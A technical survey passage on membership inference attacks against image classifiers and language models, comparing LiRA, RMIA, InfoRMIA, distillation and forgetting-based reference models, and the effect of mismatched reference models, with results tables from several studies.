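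A single model can still do well if it is close enough to the target. Banaei and colleagues compared their OLMo 2 model with a version the developer had trained with the same recipe and data mixture but a different random data order. Subtracting its loss gave an AUC of 0.745, compared with 0.767 for the reference model that also matched the target's data order. This reference model repeats only the last 50 billion tokens of training, about 1% of the total, starting from a checkpoint the developer had published. Repeating only that stage saves compute, but the comparison is then informative only about documents that entered training during it. The method also requires the developer to publish the intermediate model and the data. Banaei and colleagues note that an attacker who had to reconstruct the data mixture from a written description would probably do worse.

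### LiRA on language models trained from scratch

Hayes and colleagues wanted to find out why membership inference had worked so poorly on pretrained language models. The attacks may have been weak because researchers avoided training reference models, or the language models may have leaked too little information for any attack to detect. Nobody had tested this with a strong attack at scale because of the cost.

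The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 design, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For each experiment, they trained each model on a random half of a fixed pool of texts from C4. The largest pool had 100 million texts, while earlier studies with strong attacks had used fewer than 100,000. In the main experiments, each model was trained for one pass over its data, as is usual for large language models, and on 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, the result of a 2022 study of how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data.

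LiRA here scored each text by its loss instead of the logit that works best on image classifiers. On a model with 140 million parameters, its AUC was 0.678 with the loss and 0.576 with logits averaged over the text.

They then varied the number of reference models for the 140-million-parameter target, which had trained on 7 million texts. From 1 to 8 reference models, the AUC rose by 13.3% in relative terms. From 8 to 64 it rose by another 7.6%, and from 128 to 256 by only 0.2%. In absolute terms that is approximately:

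| Reference models | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.594 |
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.678 |
| 128 | 0.683 |
| 256 | 0.684 |

Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models in the rest of their experiments. With 4 models, LiRA did worse than RMIA, an attack designed to need few reference models, but it did better than RMIA with more than 16.

These figures are AUCs, and an AUC can level off while the TPR at a very low FPR is still improving. The result is therefore a good guide for roughly ranking many texts, but less so for judging a few with near-certainty.

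### Model size

Because the amount of data grew in proportion to the model, Hayes and colleagues expected LiRA to do about equally well at every size. It did not:

| Parameters | Training texts | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
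| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

The AUC rises, stays level, drops, recovers and drops again. Hayes and colleagues have no firm explanation. They mention that small differences between training runs can greatly affect the TPR at low FPRs, and that other scaling laws would have given each model a different amount of data.

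The training recipe may also play a part. Hayes and colleagues trained the 140-million-parameter model for ten epochs, or passes over the data. After the first epoch the AUC was 0.573, compared with 0.678 for the same design trained for one epoch on the same amount of data. They attribute the gap to the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), which was very different in the two runs at that point. The gap of 0.105 is two-thirds of the whole range in the table, so a recipe that suits some sizes better than others could produce an uneven pattern like this one. However, the AUC stayed between 0.660 and 0.676 when only the shape of the learning-rate schedule changed in a one-epoch run.

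When they gave every model the same 8.3 million texts, the TPR at each fixed FPR rose steadily with model size. They repeated this experiment 16 times, and the results varied most for the larger models and at the lowest FPRs. Against one target, the attack failed completely at low FPRs despite an ordinary AUC. A developer who audits only one training run could therefore get a misleading answer about the training recipe.

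### Repeated training and dataset size

The AUC stayed below 0.7 in every one-epoch run at the Chinchilla ratio. To exceed 0.7, Hayes and colleagues had to depart from ordinary training conditions.

Training for more epochs had the largest effect. The attack's AUC for the 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten. For a 44-million-parameter model, with the total number of training tokens held constant, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. When the 140-million-parameter model was trained on a much smaller dataset of 524,000 texts, the AUC was 0.604 after one epoch, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and the attack was almost perfect after 13.

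The higher AUC did not always come with more confident detections. At very low FPRs, LiRA sometimes found fewer members after later epochs than after earlier ones.

Banaei and colleagues observed a similar effect of repetition in a model with a more realistic training history. They inserted arXiv papers into OLMo 2's training data, some more than once. At an FPR of 1%, they could identify 6% of the papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These percentages are rough because each level had only about 100 pairs of papers, but the trend is clear. A document that appears on many websites is in a similar position to one that the model trained on for several epochs.

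Removing near-copies from C4 barely changed the AUC, which went from 0.683 to 0.680. But the filter removed only texts that began with the same passage as another text, about 4% of the total, so this is weak evidence that duplicates don't matter.

The AUC also depended on the number of training texts. Hayes and colleagues trained the 140-million-parameter model for one epoch on between 50,000 and 10 million texts. The AUC peaked at 0.753 for about 1 million texts and was below 0.7 for the smallest and largest datasets. The model trained on 50,000 texts may leak little because it took very few training steps and hardly learned anything, even though each text makes up a larger part of its training data.

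### The thousand highest scores

An AUC of 0.68 averages over all the texts, but the attack should be most reliable on those with the highest LiRA scores. Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 highest-scoring texts for the 140-million-parameter model and found that 713 were members and 287 were not.

The pool held about 14 million texts, half of them members, so flagging these 1,000 gives an FPR of about 0.004% and a TPR of about 0.01%. The attack did much better than chance, since a random 1,000 would include about 500 members. But more than a quarter of its most confident predictions were wrong, and it missed almost all of the 7 million members.

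They then tested whether the model could recite these texts. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each one and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. None of the 713 members was extractable with any meaningful probability. For the easiest one, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, because the model produces the right continuation about once in 100,000 attempts.

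This is possible because extraction requires the model to assign a text a high probability, while LiRA only requires the target's loss to be closer to what IN models produce than to what OUT models produce. If a text has a loss per token of 3.20 ± 0.02 under OUT models and 3.10 under IN models, then a loss of 3.11 under the target is strong evidence of membership. But if that text is 50 tokens long, the target gives it a probability of only about 10⁻⁶⁸. Earlier researchers, including the team that extracted training data from GPT-2, had treated the two attacks as closely linked, but Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between them in this model.

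### Verdicts on single texts

An attack can classify the same text differently from one training run to the next. Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models with 140 million parameters each on random halves of 16.8 million texts, then attacked each model with LiRA, using the others as reference models. For each text, they recorded the probability of membership that LiRA gave for each model trained on it. A likelihood ratio of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

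Averaged over all the texts, that probability was 0.543. For a typical text it varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.143, and for many texts by more than 0.2. If the values are normally distributed, a text with average mean and spread gets a probability below 0.5, and so is wrongly classified, for about 38% of the models trained on it. These models differ only in the other texts in their training data and the random choices made in training.

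Longer texts and texts with unusual words were more often among the most vulnerable to membership inference. Texts that appeared late in training were also easier to detect than those that appeared early.

Banaei and colleagues did not find this last effect in OLMo 2 1B, where when a document was inserted hardly affected how visible it was at the end of training. Reading a document early lowered the model's loss on it by 0.084 per token at first, but only 21% of that drop survived to the end. Reading one late lowered the loss by just 0.022, but 82% of that survived, so about 0.018 remained in both cases. The early drop was larger because the learning rate was higher then. The learning rate fell to zero in this stage of OLMo 2's training, but only to a tenth of its peak in the models of Hayes and colleagues. Late texts therefore still had a sizeable effect on those models, which may explain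 the difference.

### Earlier weak results, and larger models

Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that even an attack with a borrowed reference model reached an AUC of only 0.558 against the largest Pythia model. Their results left open whether the attacks or the signal were too weak. Experiments by Hayes and colleagues show that both were. LiRA reached an AUC of almost 0.7 on some pretrained language models, so they contain a signal that attacks without reference models miss. But the signal is weak after a single epoch of training, and even 128 matching reference models were not enough to identify training data reliably. Against the targets with 489 million and 1,018 million parameters, LiRA did no better than the attack with one borrowed reference model had done against Pythia, though the data and models are too different for an exact comparison.

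Hayes and colleagues overstate their results when they describe them as an upper bound on what attacks that need less compute can achieve in this setting. Rossi and colleagues built a token-by-token version of LiRA that had a TPR several times higher than plain LiRA's on a fine-tuned model. Whether it would help as much on models trained for a single epoch is unknown, but LiRA's limit may not apply to every attack.

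Their largest model had about a billion parameters, and the results show no trend that could be extrapolated to models hundreds of times larger. When the data grew in proportion to the model, the AUC rose at some sizes and fell at others. When the data was held constant, larger models leaked more, but developers do not train that way. Developers have also moved away from 20 tokens per parameter. OLMo 2 1B, for example, was trained on 4 trillion tokens. More tokens per parameter should weaken the effect of each document, while repeated copies in the data would strengthen it, and these experiments do not show which effect is larger in a commercial model.

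The experiments also gave the attacker advantages that an outsider would lack, since the reference models had the target's exact design and training recipe and were trained on data from the same pool. Hayes and colleagues suggest that, with more compute, researchers might work out scaling laws for membership inference that predict a large model's leakage from that of smaller ones. Their results for the eight sizes they tried were irregular, so such a law would need many more training runs at each size, with different random seeds and learning rates, before anyone could use it to predict the leakage of a frontier model.

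## Attacks that need fewer reference models

LiRA needs dozens of reference models mainly because it estimates a variance for every record. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduces the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA), which is designed to work with as few as one reference model. RMIA estimates only an average for each record and compares the result with the same calculation on other records.

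### This record or a random one?

If a record x was not in the training data, some other record was there in its place. RMIA therefore compares two explanations of the target model h. Either x was in its training data, or a random record z from the same population was there instead. The likelihood ratio is

LR(x, z) = Pr(h | x in the training data) / Pr(h | z in the training data)

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly for a neural network. Bayes' rule replaces Pr(h | x) with Pr(x | h) × Pr(h) / Pr(x), and Pr(h) then cancels. This leaves

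LR(x, z) = ratio(x) / ratio(z), where ratio(x) = p(x) / p̄(x)

Here p(x) is the target model's confidence in the correct label of x, and p̄(x) is the average confidence of the reference models. A ratio above 1 means the target predicts the record better than a typical model does.

The online attack works as follows:

1. Train reference models on random samples of the population, so that half of them are IN models for x and half are OUT models.
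2. Divide the target's confidence on x by the reference models' average confidence on x.
3. Draw random population records that the target did not train on, and compute the same ratio for each.
4. Count the population records that x beats, meaning those for which ratio(x) is at least γ times ratio(z). The share of records beaten is the membership score.
5. Flag x as a member if the score is at least β.

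Zarifzadeh and colleagues set γ to 2 and found that the results hardly changed unless γ was very high. With γ = 1, the score is a record's percentile among non-members. About 1% of non-members rank above 99% of the others, so β = 0.99 gives an FPR of about 1%. An auditor can therefore choose the FPR in advance, but it is an average over all records and may be far from the rate for a particular record.

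They also tried to compute LR(x, z) without Bayes' rule, by fitting normal curves to the logits of models trained with x but not z, and with z but not x. With 64 reference models, this was slightly better than using Bayes' rule. With 4, using Bayes' rule gave a 6.6% higher AUC on CIFAR-10, because four models are too few to fit the curves.

### Estimating the missing IN models

Offline RMIA has only OUT models, so the attacker has to guess how much higher the average confidence of IN models would be. Zarifzadeh and colleagues use a straight line:

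IN average = a × OUT average + (1 − a)

p̄(x) = ½ × ((1 + a) × OUT average + (1 − a))

A confidence of 1 under the OUT models stays at 1, and a confidence of 0 rises to 1 − a. With a = 1, training on a record does not change its confidence, so p̄(x) is the OUT average.

To choose a, the attacker simulates an attack on one of their reference models, whose members they know, using another as the reference. They try several values of a and keep the one with the highest AUC. An attacker with only one reference model attacks that model, using the real target as the reference. The best values were 0.2 for Purchase100, 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, 0.6 for CIFAR-100 and 1 for ImageNet.

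On CIFAR-10, using a = 1 lowered the AUC by up to 5.5%, probably because hard non-members cause the same problem here as they do with subtraction. Suppose the target gives a hard non-member a confidence of 0.01 and the only reference model gives it 0.001. With a = 1, the ratio is 10, which looks like strong evidence of membership. With a = 0.3, p̄(x) is 0.351 and the ratio is 0.03. The correction sets a minimum for p̄(x), so a record that the target predicts badly always gets a low ratio. RAPID addresses the same problem by using the raw score alongside the calibrated one.

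### A worked example

Suppose that the target gives a record x a confidence of 0.90, and the OUT models average 0.30. With a = 0.3, p̄(x) = 0.65 × 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.545, so ratio(x) = 0.90 / 0.545 = 1.65. The attacker compares x with four population records:

| Population record | Target's confidence | OUT average | p̄(z) | ratio(z) | ratio(x) / ratio(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.987 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
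| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.870 | 0.80 | 2.05 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.610 | 0.33 | 5.04 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.513 | 1.85 | 0.89 |

With γ = 2, x beats B and C, so its score is 2/4 = 0.5. With γ = 1, it also beats A, which raises its score to 0.75. Record D has a higher ratio than x, even though the target never trained on D, because the target happened to predict D much better than the reference models did.

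If the target and the OUT models all give an easy record a confidence of 0.97, its ratio is 0.99. With γ = 2, it beats only C, so its score is 0.25. LOSS would have ranked this record above x.

### What the population records add

In this example, RMIA ranks records as the ratio alone would, except that it can tie records with different ratios. With a single target model and one query per record, RMIA compares every tested record with the same population records, whose ratios stay the same, so a record with a higher ratio beats at least as many of them. The population records turn the ratio into a score with a predictable FPR, but they can't improve the ranking.

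This casts doubt on one explanation Zarifzadeh and colleagues give for RMIA's success, that earlier attacks lack a comparison with population records. The ratio itself is a better explanation. If p̄(x) averages only OUT models, the log of the ratio is τ(x) − loss(h, x), which is the best possible score in the theory of Sablayrolles and colleagues when T = 1.

Using too few population records worsens the ranking because many tested records tie. On CIFAR-10 with 254 reference models, the AUC rose from 0.587 with 25 population records to 0.683 with 2,500 and 0.692 with 25,000. Zarifzadeh and colleagues conclude that a population sample a tenth the size of the training set is enough.

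### RMIA against LiRA and Attack R

They trained models on random halves of each dataset, attacked ten of them and averaged the results. Each cell gives the AUC, then the TPR at 0.01% FPR. The online attacks use equal numbers of IN and OUT models, and a dash marks a combination they did not report in these comparisons.

| Attack | 1 model | 2 models | 4 models | 127 models | 254 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
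| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| Attack R | 0.637, 0.07% | 0.634, 0.32% | 0.635, 0.65% | 0.644, 1.52% | – |
| LiRA, offline | 0.532, 0.48% | 0.544, 0.67% | 0.546, 0.97% | 0.552, 1.37% | – |
| LiRA, online | – | 0.640, 0.76% | 0.670, 1.38% | – | 0.720, 3.39% |
| RMIA, offline | 0.686, 1.19% | 0.701, 1.71% | 0.710, 2.91% | 0.717, 4.18% | – |
| RMIA, online | – | – | – | – | 0.723, 4.31% |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
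| Attack R | 0.816, 0.06% | 0.815, 0.31% | 0.818, 0.63% | 0.834, 4.80% | – |
| LiRA, offline | 0.690, 0.54% | 0.722, 1.52% | 0.736, 2.26% | 0.758, 2.53% | – |
| LiRA, online | – | 0.846, 1.15% | 0.878, 3.64% | – | 0.915, 10.85% |
| RMIA, offline | 0.872, 2.06% | 0.889, 4.90% | 0.898, 7.05% | 0.906, 11.45% | – |
| RMIA, online | – | – | – | – | 0.910, 11.35% |

With one reference model, RMIA's AUC on CIFAR-10 is already close to its maximum, but its TPR at 0.01% FPR keeps rising, from 1.19% with one model to 4.18% with 127. An attacker who needs near-certain predictions therefore still gains from training more reference models. The offline version performs almost as well as the online one, so an attacker loses little by not training IN models.

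Membership was much harder to detect on ImageNet. With one reference model, RMIA had an AUC of 0.722 and found 0.06% of members at 0.01% FPR, compared with 0.709 and 0.02% for Attack R. With four models, RMIA found 0.45%, and no other attack found more than 0.07%.

Some of RMIA's lead over Attack R comes from extra queries. RMIA and LiRA used 18 altered copies of each image, which Attack R cannot use. With one query per image and 127 OUT models on CIFAR-10, RMIA still led, with an AUC of 0.687 and a TPR of 2.42%, compared with 0.644 and 1.52% for Attack R.

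The offline LiRA results are also surprisingly poor. Carlini and colleagues found the offline attack only modestly weaker than the online one, but here its AUC on CIFAR-10 is below the 0.582 of plain LOSS, even with 127 models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the original code and note that other researchers have had the same difficulty. Comparisons between RMIA and offline LiRA are therefore less informative than those with online LiRA.

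They also tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers using non-members from a different dataset, CINIC-10. RMIA's AUC was at least 21% higher than Attack R's, and offline LiRA did little better than guessing. For this test they set a to 0, which keeps p̄(x) at 0.5 or above. Performance on such non-members matters to an attacker who sorts through large amounts of generated text, as in the GPT-2 study, where most candidates don't resemble the training data.

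### When LiRA catches up

With 254 reference models, online LiRA and online RMIA are nearly equal. LiRA has the higher AUC on CIFAR-100 (0.915 against 0.910). RMIA has the higher TPR at 0.01% FPR on both datasets, but its lead of half a percentage point on CIFAR-100 is much smaller than the standard deviation across target models, which is about 2 points.

Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA overtook RMIA on language models trained from scratch when there were more than 16 reference models. RMIA may fall behind because it ignores how much each record's score varies. The "steady" and "erratic" records from the discussion of LiRA have the same averages but very different spreads. LiRA's likelihood ratio is far higher for the steady record. RMIA's ratio is about 1.04 for the steady record and 1.16 for the erratic one, so RMIA ranks the erratic record higher, although that record's score is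 hardly evidence of membership.

An attacker with four models can't measure the spread of a record's scores, so RMIA loses nothing by ignoring it. With many models, the attacker can use the spread. On CIFAR-10, the attack by Carlini and colleagues did only slightly worse when they gave all records the same variances, which fits with RMIA performing about as well there. The spread may vary more between records in language models, but Hayes and colleagues did not design their experiments to test that.

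### InfoRMIA: averaging instead of counting

RMIA's score is a count, so with 100 population records it can take only 101 values. If more than 0.1% of non-members share the highest value, any threshold that detects members has an FPR above 0.1%.

Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, replace the count with an average. They treat the problem as a composite hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis consists of many possible cases, one for each record z that could have been in the training data instead of x. RMIA tests x against each case separately and counts the wins. Their attack, InfoRMIA, combines the cases into one average and makes a single comparison:

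score(x) = log ratio(x) − weighted average of log ratio(z) over population records z

The weight of each z is p̄(z), scaled so that the weights add up to one. In the worked example, log ratio(x) is 0.50 and the weighted average over A, B, C and D is −0.18, so the score is 0.69 when rounded only at the end. The easy record's score is 0.17. The score has no γ to choose, and a small difference in the ratio always gives a small difference in the score.

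Tao and Shokri describe this as a Bayes factor, though a Bayes factor would normally average the likelihoods, not their logarithms. Either average is the same for every x, so the choice does not change how records rank against one target. For the same reason, the number of population records does not affect InfoRMIA's ranking, as Tao and Shokri confirm in a footnote. An attacker who only wants to rank records for one model could therefore leave the population records out. The average matters when the attacker compares scores from different target models.

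They tested the attacks offline with four reference models on CIFAR-10, Purchase100 and AG News, a collection of news articles on which they fine-tuned GPT-2. Each cell gives the AUC and the TPR at 0.1% FPR.

| Dataset | Population records | RMIA | InfoRMIA | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 100 | 0.857, 0.0% | 0.878, 12.0% | 0.864, 1.8% |
| AG News | 1,000 | 0.877, 1.6% | 0.878, 12.0% | 0.864, 1.8% |
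| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.823, 0.0% | 0.833, 5.8% | 0.824, 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.833, 0.0% | 0.833, 5.8% | 0.824, 0.1% |
| Purchase100 | 1,000 | 0.531, 0.0% | 0.575, 0.3% | 0.540, 0.1% |
| Purchase100 | 10,000 | 0.543, 0.0% | 0.575, 0.3% | 0.540, 0.1% |

With enough population records, RMIA's AUC on AG News and CIFAR-10 almost reaches InfoRMIA's, as expected if the two attacks rank records the same way except for ties. The ties hurt performance at a low FPR, where the original RMIA found fewer members than even LiRA in every row.

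RMIA's 0.0% on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with the 2.9% that Zarifzadeh and colleagues reported at a stricter FPR with the same number of reference models. Tao and Shokri attribute their lower figures to training and attacking without altered copies of the images, but that does not obviously explain a complete failure. They also warn that several public versions of RMIA contain errors, so readers comparing papers should check which code produced the RMIA results.

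For language models, Tao and Shokri also propose a version that scores each token. The population at each position is all the other tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the attacker doesn't need to collect population records. The text's score is the average of its token scores. With one reference model and GPT-2 fine-tuned on AG News for one epoch, this version found 20.2% of members at 1% FPR, compared with 23.0% for ordinary InfoRMIA and 3.6% for LiRA.

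The attack barely worked on pretrained Pythia models. Tao and Shokri used a 160-million-parameter Pythia model as their reference after a single training step, because it had seen almost none of the training data. The AUC, averaged over seven kinds of text, was between 0.520 and 0.530 for the four target sizes, about the same as for the plain loss. At 0.1% FPR, the attack found 0.1% to 0.3% of members, compared with 0.7% to 1.2% for the plain loss. A model that has taken one step has also learned almost nothing, so it can't show which texts are difficult.

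### Continuing to train the target

RMIA needs only a handful of reference models, but each one still takes about as much compute to train as the target. If the attacker has the target model's weights, Watson and colleagues' calibration by forgetting produces each reference model with less compute, by continuing to train a copy of the target on other data.

The method relies on the fact that neural networks tend to forget old data when they train on new data. Earlier research found that networks are most likely to forget examples with unusual features, and that they forget largely the same examples in every run. Membership attacks also work best on unusual examples. After enough further training, the copy should predict a forgotten member about as badly as an OUT model would.

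| Score on CIFAR-10 | AUC, raw | AUC, newly trained reference | AUC, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.676 | 0.731 | 0.708 |
| Gradient norm | 0.678 | 0.787 | 0.762 |

When the attack used the loss, forgetting kept a little over half of the improvement. On German Credit it kept about half, giving an AUC of 0.594. When the target had trained on altered copies of the CIFAR-10 images, forgetting did better than a new model if the attack used the gradient norm (0.707 against 0.666), but worse if it used the loss.

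The copy starts out as an IN model for every member. If the attacker stops training it early, the copy still predicts members too well, which makes their calibrated scores too small. Longer training reduces this effect but also reduces the compute saved. Watson and colleagues say that the copies generally needed fewer epochs than new models, but they don't report how many fewer. They also had to tune the learning rate and batch size to bring each copy's accuracy close to the target's.

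The main obstacle is that this method requires the model's weights. Developers auditing their own models have them, as does anyone attacking a model with public weights, but someone who can only query a commercial service can't use the method.

### Training the reference models to imitate the target

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. An attacker with only query access to the target can use it as the teacher and train reference models that behave more like it than ordinarily trained ones would.

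In Attack D, from Ye and colleagues, the attacker queries the target on records from the population and trains each reference model on the probabilities that the target returned, instead of the true labels. After that, the attack is the same as Attack R.

The aim is to imitate models trained on the target's own training data without the record in question. An outsider doesn't have that data, so the distilled models train on other records, but the target's outputs carry over some of what it learned from its own. On Purchase100, this gave a small and consistent improvement with 1,000 models of each kind:

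| Training records | Attack R, AUC | Attack D, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.840 | 0.876 |
| 5,000 | 0.799 | 0.821 |
| 10,000 | 0.755 | 0.768 |

Ye and colleagues also ran the attack that Attack D is meant to approximate, in which the reference models train on all of the target's training data except one record. With the threshold set for an FPR of 30%, Attack D agreed with this attack on 97% of members and 82% of non-members, while Attack R agreed with it on 80% and 72%.

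But at that threshold Attack D wrongly flagged 63% of non-members, about twice the intended rate, while Attack R flagged 34%. The distilled models evidently had higher losses on these records than the target did, whether or not the target had trained on them. An attacker can still rank records by Attack D's scores, but can't rely on its thresholds to give the intended FPR.

Attack D saves no compute, because the attacker has to train a new set of models for every target. Ye and colleagues therefore tested it on only three targets, compared with ten for their other attacks.

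### Distilled models in LiRA

Galichin, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *GLiRA*, ran offline LiRA with 128 OUT models distilled from the target, meaning that they were trained to match its outputs. They trained no IN models because a distilled model may not reproduce the small differences between the target's behaviour on members and non-members.

They tried two measures of how far each student's outputs are from the target's. One was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The other was the squared difference between the raw outputs from which the models compute their probabilities. With both measures, the attack worked best when the students were trained without the true labels.

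These are the TPRs at 0.1% FPR when the target and the reference models all used the same design, ResNet-34, and trained on separate images:

| Dataset | Offline LiRA | GLiRA, divergence | GLiRA, squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30% | 5.29% | 6.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.13% | 14.49% | 17.62% |
| CINIC-10 | 3.18% | 6.83% | 5.02% |

The squared difference worked better at this FPR on the first two datasets, but the divergence gave a higher AUC on all three (0.694 against 0.534 on CIFAR-10). Offline LiRA's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.510, which supports the low figures that Zarifzadeh and colleagues obtained for it.

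With distillation, the attacker does not need to know the target's design, since the students learn directly from its outputs. But the attacker needs the target's full list of probabilities for every image the students train on, while RMIA needs only the confidence in the correct label for the tested records and the population sample. GLiRA does not strictly need the raw outputs. Because they add up to nearly zero in these classifiers, the attacker can estimate them by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average logarithm. Galichin and colleagues found that this worked about as well as using the raw outputs.

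*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) describes distillation as a way to reduce the compute needed to train reference models. The GLiRA experiments show no such reduction. Galichin and colleagues trained every model, including the target, for 100 epochs and left reducing the number of reference models to future work.

Preen and Smith consider secure research facilities, where auditors may have to check many candidate models before allowing any out. Distillation would take these auditors more compute than ordinary reference models do, because each candidate would need its own set of distilled models, even when several share a training recipe.

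## When the reference model does not match the target

A reference model works best when it differs from the target only in the records it trained on. Building one takes detailed knowledge of the target, and an outsider usually has to guess some of the details. Depending on which guesses are wrong, the attack can lose almost nothing or end up little better than one with no reference model.

### What the attacker has to know

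In the membership inference game defined by Carlini and colleagues, the adversary has query access to the target and records from the target's training distribution. To train good reference models, the adversary also needs the target's architecture and training recipe. The table shows who usually has each of these.

| What the attack needs | Auditor inside the developer | Outsider, target with public weights | Outsider, closed service that returns only text |
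|---|---|---|---|
| Records from the same distribution | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Training recipe | Yes | Often in part | Rarely |
| Loss or confidence on a record | Yes | Yes | No |

An auditor at the developer can rerun the training program on different records and compute any loss they want. Outsiders often have only some of this access. Many recent attacks on language models target a public model that someone has fine-tuned on private data. The outsider then knows the architecture and can use the original public model as a reference, but has neither the private data nor anything sure to resemble it. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, point out that good public data may not exist in fields such as medicine, where privacy matters most. *In-Context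 Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) also notes that the assumption that reference data matches the training data often fails in practice.

The attacker also needs the target's losses. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the target's loss on every token, either because the fine-tuned weights are public or because the server returns it. vLLM, a common program for running language models, can be set to do this. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, assume a commercial service that returns probabilities or losses and also lets customers fine-tune the original model, so the attacker can train a reference model even if the weights are secret.

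Fu and colleagues suggest that an attacker who sees only generated text may not have enough information for a valid attack. The attacks described so far would have no target loss to compare with the reference model's, however well the reference model matched the target.

### Image classifiers, one mismatch at a time

In Carlini and colleagues' main experiments, the reference models' training images overlapped with the target's, which would probably not happen in a real attack. To see whether this matters, they used CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with 210,000 ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. They trained the target and 128 OUT models on 50,000 images each. The attack did just as well when the attacker's images were entirely separate from the target's.

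Carlini and colleagues then trained the target on the CIFAR-10 images and the reference models on the ImageNet images, which had the same classes but came from a different source. The TPR at low FPRs fell, but the AUC was much higher than before. They did not explain the rise in AUC. It could happen if some of the non-members in the test were ImageNet images. The target would predict CIFAR-10 images better than the reference models did and ImageNet images worse, so the attack could raise its AUC by separating images by source.

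For the other mismatches, the attacker had the right data but the wrong training procedure. For each guess at the procedure, Carlini and colleagues trained 64 reference models, ran the online attack with shared variances, and measured the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

The experiments covered six architectures: three plain convolutional networks and three wide ResNets, a family of deeper networks. The attack did best when the attacker guessed the architecture correctly, but guessing a similar one, such as a ResNet half as wide, made very little difference. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, also had little effect.

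A wrong guess about data augmentation, the altered copies of each image used in training, hurt the attack most. The options were no copies, mirrored copies, mirrored and shifted copies, or mirrored and shifted copies with patches cut out. The attacker uses this guess to train the reference models and to choose which altered copies to query. With a wrong guess, the attacker may query copies that the target was not trained on. The reference models may also overfit more or less than the target did, which moves the IN and OUT averages.

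Carlini and colleagues also tested mismatched architectures against classifiers that others had trained on CIFAR-10's full training set. Against a ResNet-34 (34 is the number of layers), the TPR was 5% with ResNet-34 reference models and 4% with ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 ones. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture would therefore lose about one detection in five, which is modest. But this attacker still had images from the target's own dataset, and the online attack includes IN models trained on the records being tested. The results don't show how much an offline attacker would lose.

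### Mattern and colleagues' comparison on text

In 2023, Mattern and colleagues measured how much the reference model's training data affects membership inference against language models. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, separately on news summaries, tweets and Wikipedia text to create the target models. Each attack compared the target's likelihood for a text with that of a single reference model of the same architecture. They call this a likelihood ratio attack, as do Fu and colleagues, but it is not LiRA.

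For a matched reference model, they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-2 on different texts from the same corpus. For more realistic reference models, they used similar data from elsewhere. The news data came either from the remaining categories of the same collection, such as health and entertainment, or from a separate collection, NewsCatcher, whose categories largely overlap with the target's. The Twitter data consisted of tweets collected for research on depression or on offensive language. They also tried the pretrained GPT-2 without fine-tuning. The table gives the share of members that each attack found.

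| Reference model | News, 1% FPR | News, 0.01% FPR | Twitter, 1% FPR | Wikipedia, 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the same corpus | 18.9% | 0.16% | 13.9% | 11.7% |
| Fine-tuned on similar data | 4.8–4.9% | 0.15% | 6.5–6.6% | not run |
| Plain pretrained GPT-2 | 4.2% | 0.16% | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| None (LOSS) | 3.5% | 0.01% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

On news at an FPR of 1%, fine-tuning the reference model on 60,000 similar summaries was hardly better than not fine-tuning it. The AUCs follow the same pattern, with 0.94 for the matched reference model, 0.78 and 0.75 for the similar ones, and 0.76 for plain GPT-2.

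The Twitter comparison is harder to interpret. Suitable tweets were scarce, so the two realistic reference models were trained on only 20,000 and 25,000 tweets, compared with 150,000 for the target and the matched reference model. The realistic models' lower TPRs may be partly due to having too little data.

The matched reference model's advantage on news also disappeared at an FPR of 0.01%, where it found roughly 96 of 60,000 members and the similar ones found 90. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because this FPR allows only six false positives among 60,000 non-members, so a few unusual texts determine the threshold. Someone who needs near-certain verdicts would not have gained from better reference data in this experiment, at least with a single reference model.

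Mattern and colleagues trained each reference model for several epochs and kept the version that gave the strongest attack. This helped the attack, since a real attacker could not choose that version without already knowing which records were members.

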